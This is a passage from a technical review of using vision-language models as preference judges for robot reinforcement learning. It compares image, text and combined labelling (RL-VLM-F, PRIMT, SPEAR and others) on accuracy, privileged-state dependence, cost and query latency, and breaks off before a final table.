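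Using image-text similarity as a reward works much less well for robot arms. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the CLIP and BLIP-2 rewards solved only CartPole. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a BLIP-2 reward ended at 0% success on the drawer task and averaged 15% over six Meta-World tasks, although it reached 72% on opening a window. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes these similarity scores as too coarse for fine manipulation, and as sensitive to the wording of the sentence and to how closely the images resemble the model's training data. A kneeling body fills much of the picture, but opening a drawer a little changes only a small part of it, so the caption "the drawer is opened" probably fits the pictures before and after about equally well.

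CLIP did much better in one of Luu and colleagues' experiments, where they trained policies on a stored set of 2,500 simulated episodes. A CLIP reward led to 63% success on the drawer task, against 67% for a reward model trained on a vision-language model's preference labels. But about half of the stored episodes were successful, and a policy that imitated them reached 61.5%, so a poor reward did little harm. When they trained a real robot arm to pick up a banana and open a drawer, the CLIP reward failed completely on both tasks.

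*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of text-based judges that supports the same conclusion. Similarity scores aligned poorly with the true task, and direct scores from a language model missed distinctions that mattered in complex environments. Reward models trained on preferences did best, though they were still noisy and sometimes rewarded unwanted behaviour. A system can also use both an absolute reward and a relative one, as in *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which learns both from preference labels.

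### Which pairs the model gets right

To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs of images into ten groups by their difference in true progress, such as the distance the drawer had moved. As the difference grew, the model gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer answers of −1. The trend was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. Overall, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

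Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with five newer models and a more cautious prompt. They took pairs of frames from a single demonstration of each task. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the models abstained on 76% of pairs and got 61.5% of the rest right. When the frames were 11 to 20 steps apart, the models still abstained on 67% of pairs but got 97% of the rest right.

So a reward model trained on these labels learns the broad stages of a task better than the fine steps between them. Wang and colleagues saw this when they plotted the learned reward along expert trajectories. The reward was noisy, with many local dips, but on the drawer and football tasks it was highest when the task was closest to complete. On Sweep Into, it peaked too early. An agent can still learn from such a reward if the dips are small enough for it to get past by exploring.

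Wang and colleagues also compared the two-stage prompt with a one-stage version on four tasks. In the one-stage version, the model received the same three questions but had to give the label straight away. Policies trained on those labels did worse on three of the tasks.

One-stage prompts were probably less accurate because the model had no chance to write out its analysis first, but a single call can include that step. Müller and Kudenko use one prompt that has a small vision-language model describe what the images have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and only then give its label in a fixed sentence. They accept that this may be less accurate than two calls. Current models often reason before they answer, so the loss of accuracy from a one-stage prompt may have shrunk since 2024.

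Müller and Kudenko can tolerate more wrong labels because they don't use the learned number as the reward. They assume that the environment already gives a reward of 1 for success, and add a bonus for progress:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the learned value of a state, mapped to between 0 and 0.9, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent gains a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher learned value, and loses it if it goes back. Bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best, so wrong labels can slow training but don't change its goal. RL-VLM-F has no separate success signal, so its labels define the goal.

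### Help from the simulator

The Meta-World results depended on several adjustments that made the pictures easier to judge. Wang and colleagues had the simulator draw the robot as transparent, so that the object stood out and the arm never blocked the view of the drawer. They also moved the camera to put the object near the centre of the picture and started each episode with the gripper close to it.

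Making the robot transparent probably works because the gripper starts near the drawer handle. Meta-World's hand-written drawer reward has one part for the handle and one for the gripper, but an image without the robot contains information only about the handle. The image is the same whether the gripper is touching the handle or on the far side of the table, so the learned reward can't rise as the gripper approaches. This doesn't matter if the gripper starts next to the handle, but from the usual starting position the arm might rarely reach the drawer.

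The policy also kept its access to privileged state. In the Meta-World tasks it still received the 39 numbers, including the exact positions of the objects, and for the cloth it received the positions of 64 points on the fabric. Only the reward came from images. The experiments show that images can replace a hand-written reward, but they do not show whether a robot could learn the same tasks from camera images alone.

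Moving the camera is easy on a real robot, but making the arm transparent takes extra work. Wang and colleagues suggest inpainting, in which software fills in the part of the picture that the robot covers. If the arm hides the handle, though, the judge will be comparing images in which the handle's position is a guess.

### What one picture leaves out

A still image doesn't show how fast or in which direction something is moving, so a pole leaning slightly to the left looks the same whether it is falling or swinging back upright. It doesn't show the order of events either, so the robot may have been pulling a half-open drawer out or pushing it shut. The image also doesn't show how hard the gripper pulled or what caused the result. A ball in the goal looks the same after a deliberate push as after a lucky bounce, especially when the robot is transparent.

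RL-VLM-F learned CartPole from single images, even though they don't show motion. The reward only had to be higher when the pole was upright, because the policy received the speeds of the cart and pole as part of its state and could learn how to keep the pole there. Maximizing the return also encourages some behaviour that a single image doesn't show. An arm that opens the drawer early spends more of the episode in high-reward states, so training favours speed even though the labels don't cover it. Single images are a weaker choice when how the robot does the task matters in itself, for example when it has to handle something gently.

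One remedy is to show the model several frames from each segment. Luu and colleagues use the first, middle and last, and adapt the two-stage prompt so that the model goes through them in order. They considered one frame too little to represent the behaviour, and 30 made each query much slower. With three frames, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which is roughly how long Christiano and colleagues' contractors took per comparison.

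The labels were still unreliable with three frames. Accuracy was about 70% for opening a drawer, sweeping a cube into a hole and opening a door, and 81% for sliding a plate. Luu and colleagues don't report the accuracy with a single frame, so it is unclear how much the extra two helped. Their policies still reached 85% success on the drawer task, compared with 87% for policies trained on correct labels. They trained these policies directly on the preferences, without a reward model.

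Some pairs of trajectories are hard to judge no matter how many frames the judge sees. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) train a four-legged robot from comparisons and point out that two trajectories can look quite different and still be equally bad.

Another remedy is to draw the motion onto a single picture. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) records the gripper's position at every step, uses the camera's known position and lens to work out where each point falls in the image, and draws the path over the last frame of the episode. The line starts bright yellow and darkens with time, so it shows the order of the movements as well as the route. GPT-4o then compares two of these pictures using RL-VLM-F's two-stage method.

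The drawn path is most useful when the final frames look almost the same. A direct reach and a wandering one can end in the same place, and the path shows the difference. For pairs like these, accuracy rose from 68% with plain final images to 84% with the drawn paths. On a real robot, sensors in the arm's joints usually provide the gripper's position, so drawing the path requires a calibrated camera but no privileged state. Singh and colleagues warn that occlusions and unusual camera angles can cause problems. The path also doesn't show force or what happened to objects the gripper wasn't touching.

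VARP also brings back the credit assignment problem for the reward model, because each label applies to a whole trajectory.

On three Meta-World tasks, success rose from below 50% with plain final images to around 80% with VARP. The arm started in random positions, sometimes outside the picture, so the setting was harder than Wang and colleagues'. But VARP also changes the reward model's loss, and the 80% figure reflects both changes:

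$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \lambda\,\bar{R}$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average total reward that the reward model predicts for the current policy's trajectories. Singh and colleagues say that the extra term stops the reward model from giving high rewards to unsuccessful behaviour. As written, however, the term raises the predicted reward of whatever the current policy does, successful or not. The term did make learning more stable in separate tests with a scripted judge, but it isn't clear why. The improvement in label accuracy is the better evidence for the drawn paths, because it doesn't involve this term.

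Neither remedy deals with force. When Wu and colleagues trained a real robot arm with a vision-language model as the judge, the main danger was that the arm would push too hard, for instance against a handle. They restricted where the arm could move and penalized it slightly whenever something stopped it from completing a commanded movement. A rule like this is simple to write and doesn't depend on what the camera shows.

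### Labelling stored data for a real robot

RL-VLM-F needs hundreds of thousands of steps of trial and error, which is slow on a real robot and unsafe near people. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to learn from recordings. The adapted method, Offline RL-VLM-F, draws random pairs of images from a fixed dataset and labels them with the same two prompts. It trains the reward model once, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and then trains a policy without using the robot again.

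The last stage uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm designed for fixed datasets. IQL estimates how good each recorded action was compared with the alternatives in the data, without having to estimate the value of actions that aren't in the data. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving far more weight to the good ones.

They first tested the system in simulation, reusing labels that Gemini had produced for RL-VLM-F. Their datasets came from a policy that acted at random, a half-trained policy and an expert one. These are the success rates for opening the drawer:

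| Reward or method | Random data | Half-trained data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Offline RL-VLM-F | 91% | 85% | 99% |
| Same reward for every step | 19% | 84% | 100% |
| CLIP reward | 0% | 24% | 99% |
| Plain imitation | 4% | 88% | 100% |

Only the first column, which uses random data, is a good test of the labels. With expert data, even a constant reward gives perfect results, because IQL then copies the expert. With random data, the policy has to find the useful actions among many useless ones. There the learned reward came close to the true one, while the CLIP reward was worse than an uninformative one.

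Venkataraman and colleagues also trained reward models on correct labels after flipping some of them. They conclude that the system can withstand 25% wrong labels. On the drawer task, success did stay at 99% with the random and expert data, but it fell to 52% with the half-trained data. In another test, they made a label more likely to be wrong the closer the two states were, and success fell to 0% with the random data and 2% with the half-trained data. Gemini's errors also cluster on similar pairs, but its labels led to 91% and 85% success. The artificial errors evidently did more harm than the real ones, perhaps because Gemini could answer −1 when it was unsure.

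In the real-world dressing task, a robot arm already holding a garment pulls one sleeve up a person's arm to the shoulder while the person keeps still. The recordings came from an earlier study with human participants and contained 485 trajectories, including some failures, and 26,158 steps in total. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 pairs of camera images. The reward model and the policy instead used depth-camera point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on the surfaces of the garment and the arm. Unlike in the simulated tasks, neither had access to privileged state.

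Venkataraman and colleagues compared the result with DP3, a strong method that imitates the recordings without any reward. For safety and consistency, they dressed a manikin and a second robot arm instead of people. Each method made five attempts with each of three garments, and an attempt ended after 60 steps or when the force passed 7 newtons. On the manikin, both methods covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, which is shaped differently from the human arms in the recordings, Offline RL-VLM-F covered 83% on average and DP3 covered 32%. DP3 kept moving straight ahead instead of following the forearm, and the garment got stuck.

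This is good evidence that the whole system works on a real robot with a soft material, but weaker evidence for the labels, because the two methods differ in more than the reward. The natural comparison would have been IQL with the same reward for every step, which did about as well as Offline RL-VLM-F on half-trained drawer data. Like that data, the dressing recordings were a mixture of successes and failures.

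GPT-4o's mistakes on the dressing images had several causes. From some camera angles, it missed that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. At the start of an attempt, the sleeve had barely moved, and the model often misjudged changes that small. In some cases it reported a clothes hanger that wasn't there. It was also unreliable on frames taken close together in time, so Venkataraman and colleagues compared only frames more than a set number of steps apart.

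## Choosing text, images or both: access, accuracy and cost

A simulator can supply a trajectory as numbers, images, or both. The choice affects which mistakes the labels contain, how easily a person can find those mistakes, and how much each label costs.

### What each input requires and misses

A text description requires exact object positions, which a real robot needs extra equipment to measure. When Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) tested policies on a real arm in *CoRe*, they located the drawer, dial and hammer with printed markers and a calibrated depth camera, and tracked points on a cloth and a rope by colour. The policies used these positions, but a text description would have needed them too. Cloth is especially difficult because the points worth tracking can change from one folding task to the next, as Yufei Wang and colleagues point out in their work on RL-VLM-F.

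Labeling from images requires neither positions nor a description, but the camera has to show the difference between the two segments. In simulation, Ni and colleagues followed RL-VLM-F in making the robot transparent and pointing the camera at the object. They also gave the judge pictures of the starting scene and the finished task, so each new task needed its own goal image.

| | Text | Images |
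|---|---|---|
| Requires | Positions of the robot and objects, and a program to describe them | A camera view that shows the objects clearly |
| Catches | Order, counts, speed, hesitation | Contact, alignment, shape, whether the task is finished |
| Typical mistake | Similar numbers taken for the same outcome | Similar pictures taken for the same behaviour |
| Checking by a person | Quick for a short summary, slow for raw numbers | Quick, but the frames may miss the decisive moment |

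The two "typical mistake" entries are based on examples from PRIMT, a system that uses both text and images. Ruiqi Wang and colleagues, who also developed PrefCLM, gave GPT-4o pairs of trajectories from Meta-World's door-opening task, once as numbers and once as frames.

The numbers worked better in two cases. In the first, neither robot opened the door and the last frames looked alike. GPT-4o could not choose between the robots from the frames, but it used the numbers to pick the one that had moved steadily towards the handle. In the second, both robots opened the door, but one hesitated and drifted backwards on the way, which was visible only in the numbers.

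The frames worked better in the other two cases. In the first, one robot gripped the handle while the other pushed at the hinge side of the door, and GPT-4o rated them equal from the coordinates. In the second, only one robot opened the door, but the two lists of coordinates looked similar, and GPT-4o concluded that both had succeeded.

A short program could probably have prevented both mistakes with the numbers by computing how far the gripper was from the handle and how far the handle had moved. The mistakes with the frames are harder to fix, because a hesitation that happens between two frames isn't in the input.

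Because four hand-picked cases can't show how often each input fails, Ruiqi Wang and colleagues had an expert label 200 pairs of trajectories from a button-pressing task. Image-based labels were generally more accurate when the trajectories looked more different, and text-based labels were generally more accurate when the trajectories differed more in how jerkily the robots moved. Each trend is based on 20 groups averaging ten pairs. The researchers evaluated each input separately, so the results don't establish which label to trust when text and images produce different ones.

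We can't tell from other papers' figures which input is more accurate, because the pairs and models differ. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare trajectories written as lists of coordinates during training, and only 58.2% of its labels matched the scripted judge's. Asking again with the trajectories in the opposite order and keeping only consistent answers raised agreement to 64.8% but doubled the number of queries.

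Ni and colleagues compared single images with short clips. Averaged over ten tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 41.6% of pairs with single images, wrong on 15.6% and undecided on the rest. With clips, it was right on 51.5% and wrong on 15.0%. The clips mainly reduced abstentions, though accuracy on the pairs where the model did choose also rose from 73% to 77%.

Labels based on images are also easier for a person to check than labels based on text. PRIMT's number format for Meta-World has 15 values per step, so a pair of 100-step segments contains 3,000 numbers, too many to check by eye. A two-sentence summary is easy to read, but the reader needs the recording to know whether it is accurate. With images, the person can look at the same images the model was given. A sample reply from Ni and colleagues' system describes a green cube in each frame of two clips and scores its progress towards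 the hole as 0.3, 0.6 and 1 in one clip and 0.3 throughout in the other. A person can compare each description and score with its frame in a few seconds.

### How PRIMT combines two answers

PRIMT uses GPT-4o to produce one label from text and another from images, then combines them with a set of rules. For the text label, the model receives each state variable as a sequence of values over time. For the image label, it receives 10 to 20 frames per trajectory in Meta-World. A program selects the first and last frames and those where the robot nearly stops, turns sharply or starts a new phase of movement. It finds these moments from the recorded states and actions, so the image label, as PRIMT is built, also depends on the simulator's state data.

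Each prompt tells the judge to analyse both trajectories, choose one or neither, then check the decision and state its certainty from 0 to 1. The program repeats the query several times, shuffling the order of the trajectories, and takes the majority answer. The confidence in that answer is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{n}{K}$$

where $n$ of the $K$ replies gave the majority answer and $\bar{c}$ is their average stated certainty. A judge that always claims to be certain but keeps changing its answer therefore gets a lower score.

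The program also measures how much the two trajectories differ. For the visual difference, it compares CLIP's vectors for the two sets of frames. For the difference in motion, it compares how abruptly the states and actions change from step to step. It rescales both results to lie below 1.

Four kinds of rules then determine the label:

- If the judges agree and at least one is confident, use their answer.
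- If they disagree, favour the image judge to the extent that it is confident and the trajectories look different.
- If they disagree, favour the text judge to the extent that it is confident and the trajectories move differently.
- If both have low confidence, record the pair as undecided.

The rules use probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true. When two statements have truth values $a$ and $b$, the value of both together is $a + b - 1$, or zero if that is negative.

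In a hypothetical pair from the drawer task, the gripper hooks the handle in segment A but slides smoothly along the drawer front, just beside the handle, in segment B. The image judge picks A in four of five replies, with an average certainty of 0.9, so its confidence is 0.85. The text judge picks B in three of five, with an average certainty of 0.7, so its confidence is 0.65. The visual difference between the segments is 0.8, and the motion difference is 0.6.

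The judges disagree, so the agreement rule has no effect. The support for A is 0.85 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.65, and the support for B is 0.65 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.25. The program divides a total of 1 among A, B and "undecided", with a penalty if A gets less than 0.65 or B less than 0.25. These minimums add up to 0.90, so both can be met without a penalty. A gets the largest share however the remaining 0.10 is divided, so the label is (1, 0).

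The same replies could have produced the opposite label if the segments had looked more alike and differed more in motion. For example, with a visual difference of 0.55 and a motion difference of 0.9, the support is 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B. When the two minimums add up to more than 1, the program can't satisfy both, and the weights on the rules influence which one it violates.

The rule for undecided pairs has an effect only when the two confidences add up to less than 1, which will be rare if the judges tend to state high certainty even when they are wrong. The paper's worked formula subtracts 3 where the standard form subtracts 2. This is presumably a misprint, because the rule as printed could never have any effect. The arithmetic above uses the standard form.

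### How much the second input helps

Ruiqi Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight simulated tasks: three from Meta-World, three from ManiSkill (another set of robot-arm tasks), and two in which a body must stand or walk. They ran each method five times per task. PRIMT did better than RL-VLM-F, which judges images, and than PrefCLM and Tu and colleagues' RL-SaLLM-F, which rely on text or code. Its average performance was 95% higher than RL-VLM-F's on Meta-World, 117% higher on ManiSkill and 68% higher on the two body-control tasks. Compared with RL-SaLLM-F, the improvements were 32%, 109% and 19%, in the same order. PRIMT was also competitive with a scripted judge, and beat it on Sweep Into and on inserting a peg.

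On a harder task, in which two arms fit a peg into a hole, PRIMT's final success rate was 64%, compared with 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for the scripted judge. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation with PRIMT lifted a block in seven of ten attempts and stacked one in six of ten, while those trained with PrefCLM succeeded four times at lifting and twice at stacking.

These comparisons overstate what the second input contributes. PRIMT also trains on trajectories written by a language model, which RL-VLM-F does not. PRIMT's reward model learned from the simulator's state, which is usually easier than learning from images, as RL-VLM-F's did. But RL-VLM-F received the same frames and prompt as PRIMT's image judge, so its weaker results are not due to being given only one image.

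The most useful evidence comes from tests that removed parts of PRIMT. When the program took the more confident judge's label instead of applying its rules for combining the two answers, performance fell sharply on both tasks tested, door opening and picking up an object, so the method of combining them matters. But none of the reported tests removed one of the inputs and kept the rest of PRIMT, so they don't directly measure the value of the second input.

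GPT-4o did poorly when it received both the numbers and the frames in one prompt and chose a label. Ruiqi Wang and colleagues suggest that the amount of material overwhelmed it. This version also lacked PRIMT's generated trajectories, so it is fairer to compare it with the methods that used only one type of input, but it did not clearly improve on those either. The result may not hold for later models, which handle long mixed inputs better. A single prompt is much simpler than a set of weighted rules, so it is worth testing again before building the rules.

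Ni and colleagues combine positions and images in the reward instead of the label. A language model writes versions of a reward function that uses measures computed from positions, such as the distance from the cube to the hole. The program keeps the version that best agrees with labels that a vision-language model gave to short clips. A separate reward model learns from images and the same labels, and the policy trains on the sum of the two rewards.

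This design let them test each part separately. These are the average success rates on seven Meta-World tasks and the returns on three tasks with cloth, rope and water, where higher is better:

| Reward | Meta-World | Fold Cloth | Straighten Rope | Pass Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code using positions | 83% | −0.32 | 18.6 | −35.8 |
| Reward model using images | 59% | −0.14 | 19.0 | −33.2 |
| Both | 99% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 |

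Positions worked better for rigid objects, and images worked better for materials that change shape. In a button-pressing task, the code alone reached 59% success and the image reward alone reached 9%, but together they reached 100%. This is clearer evidence than PRIMT's that the two kinds of information complement each other, although each result averages only three runs. Combining them also avoids having to decide which judge to rely on. However, the code still needs positions, so the method still depends on privileged state.

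### What a label costs

The PRIMT paper estimates the cost of a training run at GPT-4o's prices at the time. Dividing the Meta-World figures by the maximum of 20,000 labels gives a price per label:

| Judge | Meta-World | ManiSkill | Body control | Per label, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | $84 | $57 | $84 | 0.42 cents |
| RL-SaLLM-F | $83 | $55 | $90 | 0.42 cents |
| PRIMT | $120 | $80 | $124 | 0.60 cents |
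| People (estimate) | $1,000–2,000 | | | 5–10 cents |

On these figures, a label from a person costs 12 to 24 times as much as one from RL-VLM-F. Ruiqi Wang and colleagues estimated the cost of human labels by multiplying 20,000 labels by an assumed crowdsourcing price of 5 to 10 cents each, without buying any. The performance figure paired with that cost came from the scripted judge, which doesn't make the mistakes a person would.

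The assumed price of human labels may also be too high. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 20,000 labels take 17 to 28 hours, which would cost about $250 to $420 at $15 an hour, or 1.3 to 2.1 cents per label. Longer segments would take more time to watch, and a crowdsourcing site would add fees and some careless answers. Even so, the price advantage of a GPT-4o judge could be closer to fourfold than twentyfold.

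The model prices are uncertain too. PRIMT queries each of two judges several times for every pair, so it should cost several times as much as a method that asks one judge once. Yet in the table it costs only 43% more than RL-VLM-F on Meta-World. This may be because PRIMT's runs used fewer than 20,000 labels, in which case each label cost more than 0.60 cents.

Switching to a cheaper model changes these figures far more than choosing between text and images does. When Ruiqi Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini in PRIMT, the cost fell by 94%, to roughly $7 for a Meta-World run, and performance fell by 16% to 26% on the two tasks they tried.

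Ni and colleagues provide the most recent prices. They reran RL-VLM-F with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an average run used 5.5 million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and cost $0.79. The runs used 500 to 5,000 labels depending on the task, averaging 3,950, so each label took about 1,400 tokens and cost 0.02 cents. At that price, 20,000 labels would cost $4. These figures differ from PRIMT's partly because each query contained two pictures instead of dozens of frames.

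A more informative label can be worth a higher price. Ni and colleagues' own image judge is given eight images per query: three frames from each clip, the starting scene and the goal. For a task in which a robot hammers in a nail, 500 of these labels cost $0.31 (0.06 cents each). Each costs three times as much as a single-image label, but their full system needed only a tenth as many labels on Meta-World. An average run of that system cost $0.37, including the calls used to write the reward code.

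On the hammer task, paying for a stronger model helped less than adding a second source of information. An image reward trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels reached 49% success. Gemini 3 Flash raised this to 63%, but the cost rose from $0.31 to $1.88, or 0.38 cents per label. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 for the code raised the cost ninefold and left success at about 54%. Combining the code and the image reward, using the two cheaper models, reached about 98% for $0.37. This is one task, and the result partly reflects how well the code and the image reward happen to fit together on it. Even the most expensive of these runs cost less than $2, so price is hardly a reason to avoid a stronger judge in a single experiment.

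Free, downloadable models are another option. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the image judge, Ni and colleagues' system reached 84% success on Sweep Into and 89% on the hammer task, compared with 97% and 98% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Labels from Video-LLaVA, an older model of similar size, were too unreliable to use. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges, and a small test on the actual task is more informative.

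### Why waiting can matter more than paying

Wu and colleagues ran InternVL3, a 78-billion-parameter vision-language model, on their own computers. An average RL-VLM-F query took 29.87 seconds. At that rate, 20,000 queries run one after another would take 166 hours, or almost a week. Reaching 30% success on the drawer task took 1,640 queries. The 13.6 hours that the paper reports for this covers only the queries, and simulating the robot would add to it. The model abstained on more than half of the pairs, leaving 729 usable labels, or one for every 67 seconds of querying.

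Running a model locally doesn't make its labels free either. Wu and colleagues used eight data-centre GPUs. If the labelling model occupied all eight, 20,000 sequential queries would use about 1,330 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of one dollar per GPU-hour, each label would cost 6.6 cents, which is within the range the PRIMT paper assumes for human labels.

Most of this waiting is avoidable, because the queries within a round don't depend on one another. RL-VLM-F's schedule for the drawer task has 40 pairs per round and up to 500 rounds. If all 40 queries in a round ran at once and still took 30 seconds, the total would fall from a week to just over four hours. The rounds must still run in order, since each one depends on what the policy has learned from earlier labels. RL-VLM-F's two prompts for each pair must also run in order.

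The real saving will be smaller on local hardware, where simultaneous queries share the same processors and slow each other down. A hosted service has more processors but may limit how many queries a customer can send, as Yufei Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4V. Simultaneous querying is easiest with stored recordings, because all the pairs are available from the start and a program can submit every query at once before training begins.

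Even with a fast hosted model, labelling can take up most of a run. In Ni and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning with SAC took 0.97 hours on average and RL-VLM-F took 6.72. The extra time is about 5 seconds per label, including drawing the images and training the reward model. By the time of these tests, the labels cost less than a dollar, and the nearly six extra hours of computer time may well have cost more. Ni and colleagues' own system took 2.15 hours, mainly because it needed far fewer labels.

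PRIMT's extra queries also add time. The paper gives average training times on Meta-World of 4.3 hours for RL-VLM-F, 5.2 for RL-SaLLM-F and 6.8 for PRIMT. Collecting 20,000 labels in 4.3 hours would require more than one label per second, so either many queries ran in parallel or the runs stopped before reaching that maximum.

### The work that people still do

These prices exclude the time people spend writing descriptions and prompts, positioning cameras or supplying goal images. PRIMT needs preparation for both text and images. It also needs settings for selecting frames, which Ruiqi Wang and colleagues chose separately for each of the three groups of tasks.

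Most of this work only has to be done once. If preparing a text description takes a day, that day's work costs far more than the labels for one experiment, but it adds little to the cost per label if 50 experiments use the same description. RL-VLM-F takes little work to set up for a new task in a simulator that already has a suitable camera view, because the only new text is the goal phrase.

On a real robot, other tasks can take more human effort than labelling. Wu and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on a local workstation as the judge. The drawer task took 18,200 steps and 720 comparisons. A person put the drawer back in its starting position after each 50-step episode, about 364 times in total.

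The arm needed about a second per step, so the movements alone took around five hours. The person resetting the drawer could have labelled all 720 pairs in 36 to 60 minutes, working as fast as Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The model therefore saved at most about an hour of work for someone who had to be there anyway. In a simulated run with 20,000 labels and nothing to reset, it would save 17 to 28 hours.

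## Choosing or constructing the pairs to label

Early in training, many pairs contain no segment that is noticeably better than the other. Tu and colleagues describe a pair from a button-pressing task in which one arm drifts upwards, the other makes smaller movements back and to the left, and neither comes close to pressing the button. A scripted judge still picks a winner, because the exact rewards almost always differ slightly, but a language model has to guess or abstain. When Tu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about each pair in both orders, it failed to pick the same segment both times for 34% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task. They discarded these pairs because recording them as ties made the reward model worse.

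A program can reduce this waste by choosing more carefully among the segments the policy has already produced, or by adding better trajectories to choose from.

### The most informative pairs are often the hardest to judge

Many systems send the judge the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rule favours pairs with nearly equal returns.

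The same amount of error in the reward models produces much more disagreement between their predicted probabilities when two segments are almost equally good, because the Bradley-Terry formula is steepest when the two total rewards are equal. Suppose one reward model's estimate of the gap between the totals is 0.4 higher than another's. If the true gap is about 0, their predicted probabilities differ by about 0.10. If the true gap is about 3, they differ by only 0.02. The almost equal pairs are also the ones that people most often label wrongly.

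*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author, measured the effect on four tasks with a scripted judge that skipped close pairs. When a program chose pairs by disagreement, the judge could label only 13% to 32% of them, compared with 36% to 50% for a simpler baseline. The paper's own method learns from the skipped pairs by training a network to place segments close together if the judge could not separate them and far apart if it could. It then favours pairs at distances where clear answers are common, which raised the share of pairs the judge could label to between 47% and 76%.

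CLARIFY also helped when real people gave the labels. On a walking task with 100 labels per run, people gave a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and were right on 87% of those. For pairs chosen by disagreement, the figures were 53% and 67%. Policies trained with CLARIFY's pairs scored 421, compared with 266 for those trained with pairs chosen by disagreement.

Choosing only the clearest pairs doesn't work well. When CLARIFY did this, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on turning a dial and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into, probably because the chosen pairs were too similar.

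Selecting pairs by uncertainty looks better in results with scripted judges. Lee and colleagues found in B-Pref that it beat random selection even though it produced more ties, while selecting pairs to cover a wide range of behaviour was no better than random. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several judges with different priorities, reports that picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave only a modest gain, and that random selection achieved most of the return.

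The kind of judge probably explains much of the difference. A scripted judge's ties are correct labels that the reward model can train on. A vision-language model often mislabels close pairs, and when it abstains, the pair usually gets no label.

### Information gain

Disagreement minus the judge's own uncertainty is a better score for choosing pairs than disagreement alone. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A comparison between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but the user couldn't tell the two speeds apart. The paper also shows that one popular selection rule gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories.

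Their alternative is information gain, the amount that an answer should reveal about the reward:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward model})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when the program pools the predictions of all its reward models. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which reward model was right. If three models all predict 50%, the information gain is 0, because both answers are equally likely under every model. If they predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the pooled prediction is still 50%, but the gain is 0.35 bits, because the answer would help identify the right model.

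This works if the judge's uncertainty depends on the difference in reward, but a vision-language model's uncertainty also depends on what it can see. The judge might abstain on two images that differ by a few millimetres of drawer movement, even if a reward model treats that difference as important.

### How SPEAR chooses pairs

SPEAR, the system that Wu and colleagues built, therefore adds a small network that predicts whether the judge will answer. The score for a pair is the predicted chance of an answer multiplied by the information gain. These are three invented pairs of drawer images:

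| Pair | Predictions of three reward models | Information gain | Chance of an answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 1.0 cm and 1.3 cm | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Closed and fully open | 99%, 97%, 95% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Open 5 cm and 9 cm | 90%, 70%, 30% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The third pair has the highest product of information gain and chance of an answer. Selecting by information gain alone would give the first pair, on which the judge would probably abstain, and selecting by the chance of an answer alone would give the second, which the reward models already rank correctly.

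S-EPOA had already multiplied two similar quantities, but it added 1 to each first, so a pair could score fairly well on uncertainty alone, even if its segments hardly differed. SPEAR multiplies its two quantities without adding 1, so any pair that the judge is very unlikely to answer gets a score near 0.

SPEAR makes its prediction by comparing the two images' numerical representations from the judge's own vision encoder, both overall and region by region. The regional comparison picks up details such as whether a gripper is slightly open. The network trains on the outcome of every earlier query, recorded as "answered" or "abstained", so it can use abstentions even though the reward model can't. SPEAR keeps adjusting the predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes because the policy keeps producing new kinds of images.

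In a test on drawer data, the average squared error of the predictions was 0.151, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Using only the overall comparison raised the error slightly, to 0.154, so a simpler version without the regional comparison might do almost as well. The simpler version would also be useful with hosted models, which don't usually give access to their vision encoders, because it could take image representations from a separate model such as CLIP.

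In the last step, SPEAR chooses a batch of high-scoring pairs that also covers the range of candidates, so that each candidate has a similar pair in the batch. If one pair scores 0.14, dozens of near copies probably do too, so a batch of 40 chosen by score alone could contain 40 versions of the same comparison.

### How often the judge answers, and how often it is right

Wu and colleagues' test of five vision-language models on frames from demonstrations covered four tasks. These are the averages for each distance between frames, with two columns added to estimate what 100 queries would produce:

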